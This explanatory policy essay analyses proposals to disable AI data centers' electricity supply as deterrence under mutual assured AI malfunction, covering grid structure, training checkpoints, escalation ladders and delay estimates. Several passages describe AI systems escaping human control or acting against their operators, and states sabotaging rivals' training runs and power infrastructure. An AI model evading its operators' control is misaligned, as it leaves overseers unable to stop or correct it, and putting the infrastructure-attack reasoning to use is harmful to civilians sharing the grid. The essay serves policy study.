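# Physically disabling the power supply of AI data centers: deterrence, repair and law

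## How electricity reaches a data center and what disabling the supply means

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers, storage and network equipment. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the largest AI data centers, counts a site as one when it runs hardware specialized for AI, such as graphics processors (GPUs). Developers may use the site to experiment on AI models, train them or run finished ones for users. This work takes very large amounts of electricity. Physically disabling a data center's power supply means damaging the equipment that delivers the electricity, so that outside power stays off until someone repairs or replaces that equipment.

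Some proposals for deterrence between states include physically disabling the power supply of AI data centers. The main example is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals would respond to a state's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging its AI projects. In such proposals, attacks on the power supply come late, after milder measures have failed. Assessing these attacks requires knowing how a data center gets its electricity and how breaking the supply differs from switching it off.

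### From the power plant to the server

The electricity grid consists of three connected systems, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report for the US Congress. Power plants generate the electricity. Transmission lines carry it over long distances at more than 100 kilovolts, because less energy is lost at high voltage. Distribution lines then deliver it at lower voltage to most homes and businesses. Substations along the route pass power from one line to another and contain transformers, which raise or lower the voltage. They can also hold switching, protection and control equipment, according to EPA's *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts*. A very large customer may take its power at a higher voltage than a household does, and may own the substation that lowers it.

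Most electricity has to be generated at the moment it is used, so grid operators constantly adjust output to match demand across wide areas. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, manages transmission for more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Several utilities often share the same lines.

Most data centers buy electricity from the local utility as retail customers, and Lawson and colleagues expect developers to keep preferring this. Some sign a contract with a particular power plant, but the electricity still travels over the common grid. The plant feeds power in, and the data center takes power out in a separate transaction. Others build or buy a plant that feeds the site directly. This last arrangement is less common than announcements make it seem. According to an industry analysis that Lawson and colleagues cite, a quarter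 of planned data center capacity was to have its own plant, but by mid-2026 only about 2 gigawatts (GW) of such generation was running, 2.2% of what developers had announced.

Redundancy and backup power can both keep a data center running during a grid fault. Redundancy is spare capacity or an alternative route that keeps power flowing when one part fails. It costs money, and how much a customer has varies from place to place. Backup power comes from batteries and generators at the data center, which carry its load when the outside supply fails. Owners pay for this equipment themselves and expect to run it for very few hours a year, mostly in emergencies.

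### How much power the largest sites need

Roughly half of a data center's electricity runs the computing equipment, and cooling typically takes another 40%. U.S. data centers used about 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of national electricity consumption. The Department of Energy study that produced this estimate projects a share of 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030. Lawson and colleagues also cite analysts who consider such projections too high because they expect developers to cancel or delay many planned sites.

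Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest AI sites, as of November 2026, at about 0.8 to 1.04 GW of IT power each, which is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average. Cooling and other overheads add to the IT power. With Epoch AI's usual multipliers of 1.2 to 1.4, a site with 1 GW of IT power would need 1.2 to 1.4 GW at peak. The five largest planned sites should reach 1.5 to 2.3 GW of IT power in 2027 or 2028.

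Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits, company disclosures and similar evidence. It expects four in five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates also describe capacity, and a site may not always run at full capacity. The direction of growth is more certain than any single figure. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count.

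### Training runs and checkpoints

Of the work a power cut would interrupt, training matters most to the debate on deterrence because it produces new and more capable models. A training run is one long computation in which many processors adjust the numbers, called weights, that make up a model. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training the largest models occupies thousands of GPUs for months, with something breaking nearly every day. During 54 days of training, Meta's Llama 3 run stopped 466 times. Unexpected failures of processors and machines caused 419 of those stops, or almost eight a day.

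Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model in mid-training from which the work can resume. A checkpoint holds the weights and the running values that the training procedure uses to compute its next adjustment. Without those running values, the run could not continue exactly where it left off. In the common setup that Han and colleagues analyze, a checkpoint takes 14 bytes per weight, so a full copy of a model with a trillion weights takes about 14 terabytes.

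Where a copy of a run's saved state is stored determines which failures it survives. Copies in a machine's working memory are quick to write and load, but they are lost when that machine loses power. A second copy in a neighboring machine helps only if the neighbor stays up. When a whole rack loses power, the run has to restart from durable storage elsewhere, which is slower. Han and colleagues propose using all three kinds of copy together. They tested the design on only 16 GPUs, so their timings are weak evidence about a site with a hundred thousand, but a run at any scale would still depend on durable storage after a wide power failure.

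A sudden stop destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives operating data from a cluster of 504 GPUs that was training a model with 102 billion weights in the second half of 2025. It analyzes 523 checkpoint events over 55 days, an average of one every two and a half hours. At that rate, a stop at a random moment would waste a little over an hour of computing on average. Median downtime was longer, at 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours when staff restarted the job by hand. The site's power supply stayed intact during all of these interruptions. After a power loss, the run can resume from a checkpoint only where enough processors have power.

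### Disconnection, temporary disruption and physical disabling

Outside power can stop in ways that look alike from inside the server hall and differ greatly in law and in cost.

Disconnection means cutting supply by switching, which leaves the equipment intact. Utilities and grid operators do this under rules that customers know in advance. A 2025 Texas law requires data centers to accept being the first to lose supply in a shortage, and a survey of state laws for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) lists Texas, Nebraska and Utah as states that let utilities limit service to large users in certain cases. For the summer of 2026, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America forecast peak demand in the main Texas grid at 3.7 GW below the previous year's, because operators could now curtail more data centers when the grid ran short.

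A data center can leave the grid without shutting down its servers. In May 2026 the Department of Energy authorized the grid operator PJM to direct data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort against blackouts. Such an order can take a site's load off the grid while the servers keep working, so a government that wanted the computing to stop would have to order that too.

A temporary disruption is a power interruption that nobody with authority over the supply chose and that ends without major repairs. Storms and accidents cause such interruptions, and so could a hostile intrusion into control systems that turned equipment off without breaking it. Physical disabling means that the equipment is damaged and power cannot return until crews repair or replace it. The distinction depends on the equipment's condition afterwards, whatever the cause, so a cyberattack that wrecks machinery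 is also physical disabling.

| | Who can do it | How supply returns | Who else loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | The site's owner, the utility or grid operator, or a government with legal power over them | The same people switch it back on | Nobody, if the switching affects only the site's own connection |
| Temporary disruption | Weather and accident; a hostile state or criminals | Operators restore service with the equipment they have | Anyone on the affected part of the grid |
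| Physical disabling | Anyone able to damage the equipment, with or without authority | Crews repair or replace what broke | Customers who depend on the same equipment, unless another route can carry their load |

The first column matters for deterrence because a foreign government has no authority over its rival's switches. Unless the two governments have agreed on an arrangement beforehand, the foreign government cannot use disconnection, only some form of disruption or damage.

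The last column follows from how most data centers buy power. A site on the local utility's network uses the same lines as the homes and businesses around it, so damage to shared equipment can affect them all. A site with its own plant is more separate, though some of these plants can also send power to the grid. Even a shutdown that damages nothing can affect other users, because voltage and frequency on the surrounding grid rise when a very large load drops off without warning. Lawson and colleagues report such events in Virginia and Texas, and in May 2026 the reliability body directed grid operators to take precautions. An orderly disconnection gives the operator time to adjust, which an attack would not.

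### When a state might consider it

Deterrence proposals are aimed at a rival's AI project in peacetime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which countries limit each other's AI capabilities by threatening sabotage. They might do so because they fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage or build a system whose aims diverge from those of its makers. The measures, ranked from mild to severe on an escalation ladder, include cyberattacks, the corruption of models and, in more extreme cases, the destruction of data centers or the supply chain for AI chips. In the best outcome, the threat alone persuades governments to restrain their own projects. For this to be stable, each side would need to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it.

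States have sabotaged weapons programs in peacetime. The same work cites cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's nuclear program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Both show that governments will take such risks over a technology they fear. They are weaker precedents for attacking an electricity supply, because states run nuclear programs, while a commercial data center may also serve hospitals and banks and share its power lines with a town.

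Once two states are at war, an attack on the power supply of an enemy's AI project can no longer start the conflict, although it may widen it. The attacker's purpose also shifts from discouraging a project to depriving the enemy of something it is using or is about to use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapon development during the Second World War as a precedent. Even in war, not every power installation is a lawful target, and the harm to civilians can be at least as great as in peacetime.

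A government might also face loss of control on its own territory, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Because the state has lawful authority over the site and the grid, it would first try to disconnect the power, and would consider damaging the supply only if switching it off failed or someone prevented it. The people who would lose power are its own citizens. Governments have begun to think about such emergencies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends, among other measures, that they tighten the security around model weights. A copy of the weights outside the country can run on electricity the government does not control.

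The situations may also be hard to tell apart while they unfold. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials who had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. A government that mistook a runaway system for a hostile state's operation might retaliate against a foreign country over an accident.

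A private person who sabotages a substation to stop an AI project commits a crime, whatever the motive. A state might try to justify such an act by citing self-defense, the law of armed conflict or emergency powers over its own territory, though these justifications may fail. They are not available to individuals or campaign groups.

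## The case for treating power supply as a target of deterrence

Proposals to attack data centers to slow AI are older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME for an international moratorium on developing the most advanced AI. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated it, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that this plan assumes other countries can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than humans.

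Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM two years later, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. Like Yudkowsky, they think that states can see and interrupt a rival's AI project. But Yudkowsky wanted frontier development to stop, including in the countries that would order the strikes, while they want to prevent any one state from gaining a monopoly on power and expect rivals to go on developing AI under threat from each other. Their regime can begin without a treaty, and its possible targets include power plants.

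### Why a rival's superintelligence would be a threat

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled such a system could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. The main concern is weapons that would undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each nuclear power being able to strike back after a first attack. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gives the examples of a missile defense good enough to blunt the return strike and technology that reveals where submarines are hiding. Rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that Russia, for instance, would take no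 comfort from American assurances.

If the state lost control of the system, every country would be in danger, including its allies. Hendrycks and his coauthors think both outcomes could come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously. Hendrycks illustrates how fast this might go with a company that has about 200 researchers and suddenly gains 100,000 artificial ones, each working 100 times as fast as a human. A small lead could become very large before rivals caught up, and people would oversee little of the work.

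A government therefore has reason to fear the project whichever outcome it expects. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that introduced the strategy to general readers, considers a scenario in which China approaches superintelligence first, and concludes that this would threaten the United States whether or not Beijing kept control. Covering both outcomes makes the argument easier to accept, because officials who doubt that an AI could escape human control may still fear a rival that controls one.

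The argument does not cover every dangerous capability. Hendrycks says an AI that helps people make biological weapons would mainly empower terrorists, so the great powers would have reason to cooperate against its spread. He would not expect them to sabotage each other over it.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects reasons to doubt this first premise. Even an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might fail to neutralize a nuclear arsenal, because governments can isolate their command systems from outside networks and dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable them. Many influential people in China also appear to doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence. Delaney still thinks it about 70% likely that China will come to expect a near-total loss of power if the United States develops superintelligence alone.

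### Why sabotage would be easier than defense

The second premise is that AI projects are easier to disrupt than to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They describe security at most AI companies as lax, and they believe powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would lose time and money relative to its competitors. Hendrycks also expects that requiring security clearances would drive out much of the workforce at American companies.

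These claims are about present conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also finds that AI projects are probably visible and vulnerable as long as frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. For example, Delaney mentions that developers could move into hardened underground sites or spread a training run across many locations.

Although Hendrycks and Khoja do not list electricity among the weaknesses, it fits their premise well, because a developer that hardens a computing hall must still power it. The largest sites need about as much power as a large city, and equipment on that scale is hard to hide. Spreading the work across smaller sites is a better defense than hardening, since each site needs less power and no single outage stops the whole project.

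### Why states would make the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a government that fears a rival's AI project and can disrupt it to threaten to do so. They stress that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works by preemption. A state disrupts a project once it considers the project an imminent threat, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on a promise to retaliate after an attack. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. A developer that expects sabotage has less reason to start a project, even if it doesn't know who would carry out the sabotage.

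Critics at RAND, a policy research organization, have called threats to sabotage a rival's AI project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that threatening to sabotage such a bid is self-defense. Their answer assumes that the state making the threat has judged its rival's project correctly, because a state that mistook an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance would be the aggressor.

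The authors predict that states will threaten sabotage anyway, and recommend that governments turn those threats into a stable system. Delaney separates the two claims and estimates probabilities for the prediction. He gives 70% to the first premise, 60% to China then delaying American AI development by at least six months through sabotage, and 60% to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that the dynamic slows AI by six months or more. The figures are one researcher's judgments, but the six-month threshold is a useful test for attacks on power. An outage lasts only until supply returns or the developer finds another source, which is why critics object that such an attack only delays development.

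### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible measures on an escalation ladder. The first rung is espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building. The next is covert sabotage, such as hidden interference that makes a training run produce a worse model than its developers expected. The rival might not realize at first that anyone had attacked it.

Power plants become a target at the next rung, where the state stops hiding the disruption and launches cyberattacks on "datacenters or corresponding power plants". Kinetic attacks on the same targets, which use physical force such as missile strikes, come later, and the authors call them "likely unnecessary". The rungs above those are broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

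The steps are ordered to give the rival chances to stop. Each one shows the rival how seriously the attacking state takes the project and how much further that state might go. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even without a limit agreed beforehand, an early, limited attack shows the rival that it has crossed one. If the rival then hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, other states learn something about its intentions before they consider harsher action.

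Power plants appear on two rungs of the escalation ladder, and Hendrycks clearly prefers the lower one. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he calls a kinetic strike extremely escalatory and says a state could "just disable the surrounding power plant" instead. He wants the United States to develop cyberattacks against data centers and the plants around them, so that its threat is credible without kinetic strikes, which he considers "pretty needless". Attacking power is a small part of the overall case. The op-ed in TIME proposes cyberattacks on data centers and does not mention their electricity.

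Hendrycks does not say whether "disable" means temporary disruption or physical disabling. His remarks support targeting a power plant rather than launching a missile strike on a data center, but give much less support to damaging the plant enough to require major repairs.

### From power plants to the rest of the grid

The authors name power plants, and Delaney is one writer who extends their argument to substations and power lines. His escalating list of hostile measures includes unattributed sabotage of a data center's grid connections and, two steps higher, conventional missile strikes on data centers and grid infrastructure. He places nuclear attacks above those.

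The extension matters because most data centers draw on the common grid and have no "surrounding power plant". Many plants feed the grid, so losing one need not interrupt any particular customer. For most existing sites, a threat against the power supply may therefore be weak unless it includes the grid itself.

But the grid also serves other people, and states already deter each other from attacking it. Hendrycks says that China refrains from taking down the American grid partly because the United States would probably respond in kind. To show that a threat can work without a precise red line, Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. This example is also a reason for caution about extending Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to shared equipment. A state might damage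 the grid as a limited act against one AI data center, but its rival might see an attack on the country's infrastructure. The risk of escalation is lowest when the target is a power plant that serves only the data center, but few such plants exist.

### Why attack the supply and leave the computing halls alone

Hendrycks prefers to target the power plant because he wants the threat to be credible and to cause as little escalation as possible. A rival may doubt that a government would risk war by bombing a data center, and may find a threat to turn off its power easier to believe because it carries less risk of war. This reasoning works best for a cyberattack on a plant that supplies only the data center. A missile strike on the plant would still be an attack on the rival's territory and a serious escalation.

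The authors' premises support other reasons for targeting supply equipment, though the authors do not make that case themselves. One is that fewer people might die, because an attack on a computing hall endangers the staff inside, while a loss of outside power does not by itself injure them. But if the same equipment also supplies hospitals and homes, attacking it could harm more people than attacking the hall would. Hendrycks wants the disruption to be "surgical" and recognizes that attacking a plant that also serves a city would be more provocative.

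The chips would also survive, though this too is an inference. Advanced processors cost billions of dollars and are difficult to replace in large numbers, so destroying them would set a project back further. But it would impose a much larger loss and leave the rival with less reason for restraint. A government whose chips are intact still has something to protect by negotiating. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the rival can use those chips again once it has power, or move them to a site that already has it.

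The argument that the effect is reversible is weaker than it appears, because an attacker that has broken equipment cannot undo the damage or speed up the repair if its rival accepts its terms the next day. Damaging the power supply may still be easier to recover from than destroying a hall full of chips. But a state that values reversibility should prefer temporary disruption to physical disabling, and an agreed disconnection to both.

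Interrupting the power supply might also give the two governments time to negotiate. The authors make this claim about the ladder as a whole, and Delaney argues that a state that started with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage would allow time for talks before a full war began. By the same reasoning, cutting the power would stop a project but leave its chips intact, so the governments could discuss the conditions for restarting it.

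That kind of bargaining requires the attacker to identify itself, at least privately. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that anonymous sabotage can discourage a developer, but it cannot easily communicate a demand, because the developer does not know whose demand to meet or whether meeting it would end the attacks. A state that damages a rival's power supply must choose between denying responsibility, which lowers the risk of retaliation, and admitting it, which makes a settlement possible. As a compromise, the state can admit responsibility to the rival confidentially, but it then depends on the rival to keep the secret when the rival's own public wants a response.

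### Measures to keep the threat limited

Of the measures the authors propose to make MAIM more stable, building data centers far from cities is the most relevant to electricity. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, this would help prevent attacks from escalating into broader conflicts. Hendrycks takes the idea from "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, under which the superpowers would aim their missiles at each other's military bases and spare the cities. He applies it to power plants because disabling one that also supplies a city would hurt people uninvolved in the AI project.

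Delaney recommends putting data centers in remote places that are also separate from critical military or civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation. For a threat against the power supply, the separation matters more than the remoteness, because a data center in the desert may use the same power lines as a town a hundred miles away, while a site near a city might have a separate supply.

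Remote siting also requires a willing government, because separating data centers from everything else makes them easier for a rival to attack. Delaney recommends it only to people who prefer mutual deterrence to an American race for superintelligence. He suggests hardening the sites and investing in distributed training to those who prefer the race. A state that expects to win the race therefore has little reason to accept remote siting unless its rival accepts a similar weakness.

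Transparency is meant to help states tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial work. Hendrycks compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries inspect one another from the air so they would worry less about hidden preparations. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. They expect the threat of sabotage to give reluctant governments a reason to agree.

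Cutting power to a data center interrupts the training run along with any other work at the site, which may include services that millions of people use. To judge whether the harm would be limited, a state considering an attack would need unusually detailed information about what else runs there and who else shares the power supply. Inspectors who looked only for signs of dangerous AI research would miss much of this.

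Hendrycks also advises governments against protecting their projects too well. He argues that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take years, damage competitiveness and make the situation less stable, because rivals could no longer see what was happening. Delaney adds that a worried state is less likely to turn to kinetic attacks if cyberattacks remain effective. Security officials would find this advice hard to follow, since a weakness left open for a rival government may also let in criminals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that the regime needs security strong enough to keep AI systems away from non-state groups.

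Finally, the authors propose joint off-switches, which would let states stop the computing by prior agreement, without an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, with the threat of disruption kept in reserve in case of violations. Such a regime would look more like the treaty Yudkowsky called for in 2023, although its members could continue to develop AI within agreed limits.

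## The case that such an attack buys only delay

Critics of MAIM object that sabotage only delays a rival's AI project. The objection is especially strong for attacks on electricity, because the chips, the staff and the saved copies of the model can all survive an outage, and training can resume when the power returns. How much the objection matters depends on whether the threatened attack has to make the project fail or only make it slower and more expensive.

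### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it more likely to fail. MIRI gives the example of arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences that would leave the other side worse off even if the act succeeded, such as economic sanctions against an invader.

Cutting the power to an AI project is denial if the attacker wants the project itself to fail, and punishment if the attacker wants to cause other losses, for example by blacking out a region until the rival's government gives in. Drawing on earlier deterrence research, MIRI notes that credible denial tends to be more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But denial has to make failure nearly certain, because a government that expects to succeed a few months late has little reason to give up.

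In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that a state could tell who had attacked it. MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor attribution because it works by preemption, but the case for it then depends heavily on how well disruption works.

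### Seven conditions for a threat to work

David Abecassis examines that question in *Refining MAIM*, which he wrote for MIRI. He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, meaning a limit that triggers a response.
2. The state making the threat can detect when the rival crosses that line.
3. It can tell the rival clearly where the line is.
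4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival also believes that the state is willing to do so, despite the costs to itself.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival expects to gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

He illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threatened consequences include American military intervention and severe economic harm. The threat is mainly to punish China, so it could deter China even if an invasion would succeed.

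Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest problem is its lack of clear red lines that states can monitor. Delay is a separate weakness that affects two of the conditions. A rival that expects only a delay will doubt that the other state can stop its project, and will have a smaller loss to weigh against the gain.

### Why sabotage slows a project without making it fail

Developers can often recover from sabotage. If someone interferes with a model during training, MIRI thinks the developer may well notice before training ends, because staff track the model's performance closely. The developer can then return to the last good checkpoint or start again. A power failure is immediately obvious, and frequent checkpoints limit how much work is lost. Most of the delay would come from waiting for power to return or moving the training run to another site.

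It is hard for an attack to destroy enough hardware. MIRI's essay cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware may be of different makes and belong to different organizations, so operators would probably detect such an attack and contain it before it spread to most of the equipment. Operators would also turn off the power, a simple defense the essay mentions, because idle chips are a much smaller loss than broken ones.

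Unlike Stuxnet, an attack on the power supply can idle every chip at a site, whatever its make, once backup power runs out. But the more a developer spreads its work across sites, the closer the result comes to the partial slowdown that Abecassis expects from other kinds of sabotage.

Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act for governments and AI developers. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is limited. The results also depend on what each game's organizers assumed about sabotage, so they are better evidence of how players respond to delay than of how long a delay would last.

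*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, although it presents deterrence as a promising alternative to a race. It describes a permanent halt as implausible but suggests that deterrence could hold back the most advanced systems for a while. It adds that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. A state that mainly fears falling behind gains less from this than one that fears losing control of AI and wants everyone to slow down.

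Knowledge also survives an attack, even when hardware does not. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses a proposed agreement under which the United States and China could destroy each other's data centers after a violation. It warns that a violator might copy out its model weights and new algorithms just before losing its hardware, which would give it a head start in the race to rebuild. A developer that lost only its power supply would be in a better position, because it would normally still have its chips as well as its knowledge.

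The possible gains from AI also make delay a weak deterrent. MIRI doubts that the threat of delay would discourage a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance. To make the threat strong enough, the other side would probably have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and accept a greater risk of war.

Leaders may be more cautious than this argument suggests. Abecassis accepts that governments are often averse to risk, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the expected gain is larger. But a power outage is a poor test of this because it leaves most of the investment intact. A government might instead let private companies continue, for fear that any interference would spoil its chance of winning.

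### An estimate of the delay from destroyed chips

According to a quantitative model, physical strikes on American and Chinese AI hardware would probably delay AI progress by roughly one to five years. The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms running on it. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half as many operations, each chip counts for twice as much effective compute.

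The model's author first chose how much effective compute a country would need to train a system of a given capability, then projected how much hardware each country would have, using an existing forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on large clusters. China's share of the world's hardware starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, because the author expects tighter limits on its access to foreign chips. The author projected algorithmic progress with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which extra hardware speeds up research.

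The author then removed some of the hardware and measured how much later each country reached the target. The scenarios vary in how much hardware the attack destroys, whether it also reduces the supply of new chips, whether it happens once or continues, and whether the government gathers the surviving compute into its leading project.

Destroying even 90% of a country's existing compute in a single attack has little lasting effect if the supply of new chips continues. On current trends, each year adds more compute than the last, so new hardware soon makes up for most of the loss. The delay is much longer in the most severe scenario, which assumes that the attacker also destroys 90% of the compute the country adds every month, indefinitely. But no scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

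An earlier attack can cause a longer delay, which is why the overall range extends beyond three years. But a government that attacked early would have less evidence that its rival's project was dangerous. By the time the evidence was strong enough to justify such a drastic step, the rival would already have installed much of the hardware it needed.

Pooling the surviving compute can offset much of the damage. In these scenarios, the leading company receives nine-tenths of the country's remaining compute and of whatever the country builds later, and uses all of it for AI research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from one of the larger attacks. After some of the smaller ones, the leading company ends up with more compute than if nobody had attacked, so the attacker would have sped up the project it wanted to slow down.

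These results depend on a government determined to keep racing and willing to pay for it. The author expects attacks to frighten private investors and insurers, so the delay could be longer if the government did not replace their money. The model also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research. If algorithms improved more slowly, the loss of hardware would matter more. No country has suffered an attack like this, so the numbers cannot be checked against a historical case.

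### Why lost power is different from lost chips

The model's range of one to five years applies to destroyed chips, not to a power outage. A rival that loses its chips has to buy new ones and find somewhere to run them, whereas an outage leaves the existing chips usable.

For the same amount of compute, a power outage should therefore usually cause a shorter delay than destroying the chips. But an outage might cause just as long a delay if repairs took longer than replacing the chips would have taken and the rival could find no other site with enough power. The delay depends heavily on repair times, and also on spare electricity, because even a country with plenty of chips cannot run them without it.

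After an outage, a government could pool compute by assigning capacity at other sites to the affected project until the original site had power again. This would be easier than pooling after a large strike on chips, since most of the country's hardware would still be running.

The strike model is still a useful comparison because it concerns attacks far larger than an outage at one data center, and even those do not permanently stop a government that keeps rebuilding. A shorter loss of electricity at a single site is therefore unlikely to do so.

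### A worked example of an outage

An invented example shows how the length of an outage can differ from the delay to a project. Suppose that one site holds 10% of a project's total compute. The site loses outside power for 60 days, and backup power keeps it running for the first 2. The chips are then idle for 58 days, during which the project loses a tenth of its daily computing:

0.10 × (60 − 2) = 5.8

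The loss equals 5.8 days of work by the whole project, which is roughly the length of the delay if the developer can move work freely between sites. Staff would restart the most important training run elsewhere and postpone less urgent work, though this would not recover the lost compute.

If the run cannot move, perhaps because the other sites are too small or lack enough suitable chips in one place, it would wait the full 58 days. If everything else in the project depended on the run, the whole project could fall up to 58 days behind. In practice, researchers could keep working at the other sites, so the delay might be shorter.

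A developer may fall somewhere in between. If staff needed until the tenth day of the outage to restart the run at another site, the run would be idle for 8 days, since backup power covered the first 2. The delay would be a little longer if the new site had slower chips. The developer should lose little completed work in the move, because two days of backup power give staff time to save a checkpoint.

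The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Example | Delay if work can move freely | Delay if the run cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.8 days | Up to 58 days |
| Backup power lasts 20 days | 4 days | Up to 40 days |
| The site holds half of the project's compute | 29 days | Up to 58 days |
| The outage lasts a year | 36.3 days | Up to 363 days |

If the affected site holds 10% of the compute and work can move freely, an outage would have to last almost five years to delay this one project by six months, the threshold Delaney uses. If the run could not move and the whole project depended on it, an outage of about six months would be enough. The developer's ability to move its work therefore matters more than any other factor in the example.

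A developer may also be able to shift compute from other uses. The strike model assumes that the leading developer uses 37% of its compute to serve customers before any attack. Such a company could make up for losing a 10% site by serving fewer customers for two months. It would lose revenue and perhaps some customers, but its research might hardly slow down.

Growth would shorten the delay further. If the rest of the project doubled in capacity about every seven months, as the largest AI site does, it would replace the missing tenth in about a month. That rate may be too high for a whole project, and a developer short of chips or electricity would grow more slowly.

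The delay would also be longer if several sites lost power together, or if an attacker caused another outage after each repair. An outage near the end of a long run might hold up other teams waiting for the finished model. If the developer had no spare capacity anywhere, even a run that could be moved would have to displace other important work.

### Whether delay is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. In their view, a rival determined to build it whatever the consequences would have to spend heavily on protection against sabotage, even if no attack ever came, and would have fewer resources left for research. They doubt that a state would be that determined if it expected a strong response, so they still think MAIM would deter the most destabilizing projects.

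Protecting the electricity supply would be a burden, though perhaps not a large one. A developer could use more sites or add its own generation, and some already do both because they need more power than one grid connection can supply. These measures would also weaken later threats. Delaney notes, though, that defending against sabotage would take time and money and might let China catch up.

Critics at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives the state little reason to stop. The objection is even stronger when the threat is a power outage. In the worked example, a developer that ignores the threat loses between 6 and 58 days, while one that obeys it loses the whole project.

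Hendrycks and Khoja suggest sometimes linking the threat only to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that developers choose safer ones. Even a modest delay might then be enough to make a developer switch, provided the safer method was nearly as fast. It would be a weak incentive if the developer expected the recursion to put it years ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want to gain much more time than one outage is likely to provide. They hope MAIM can hold off destabilizing development "for some years", until states move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably. A state that wanted to gain years by causing two-month outages would probably have to attack the power supply repeatedly, while its rival adapted and the danger of retaliation grew.

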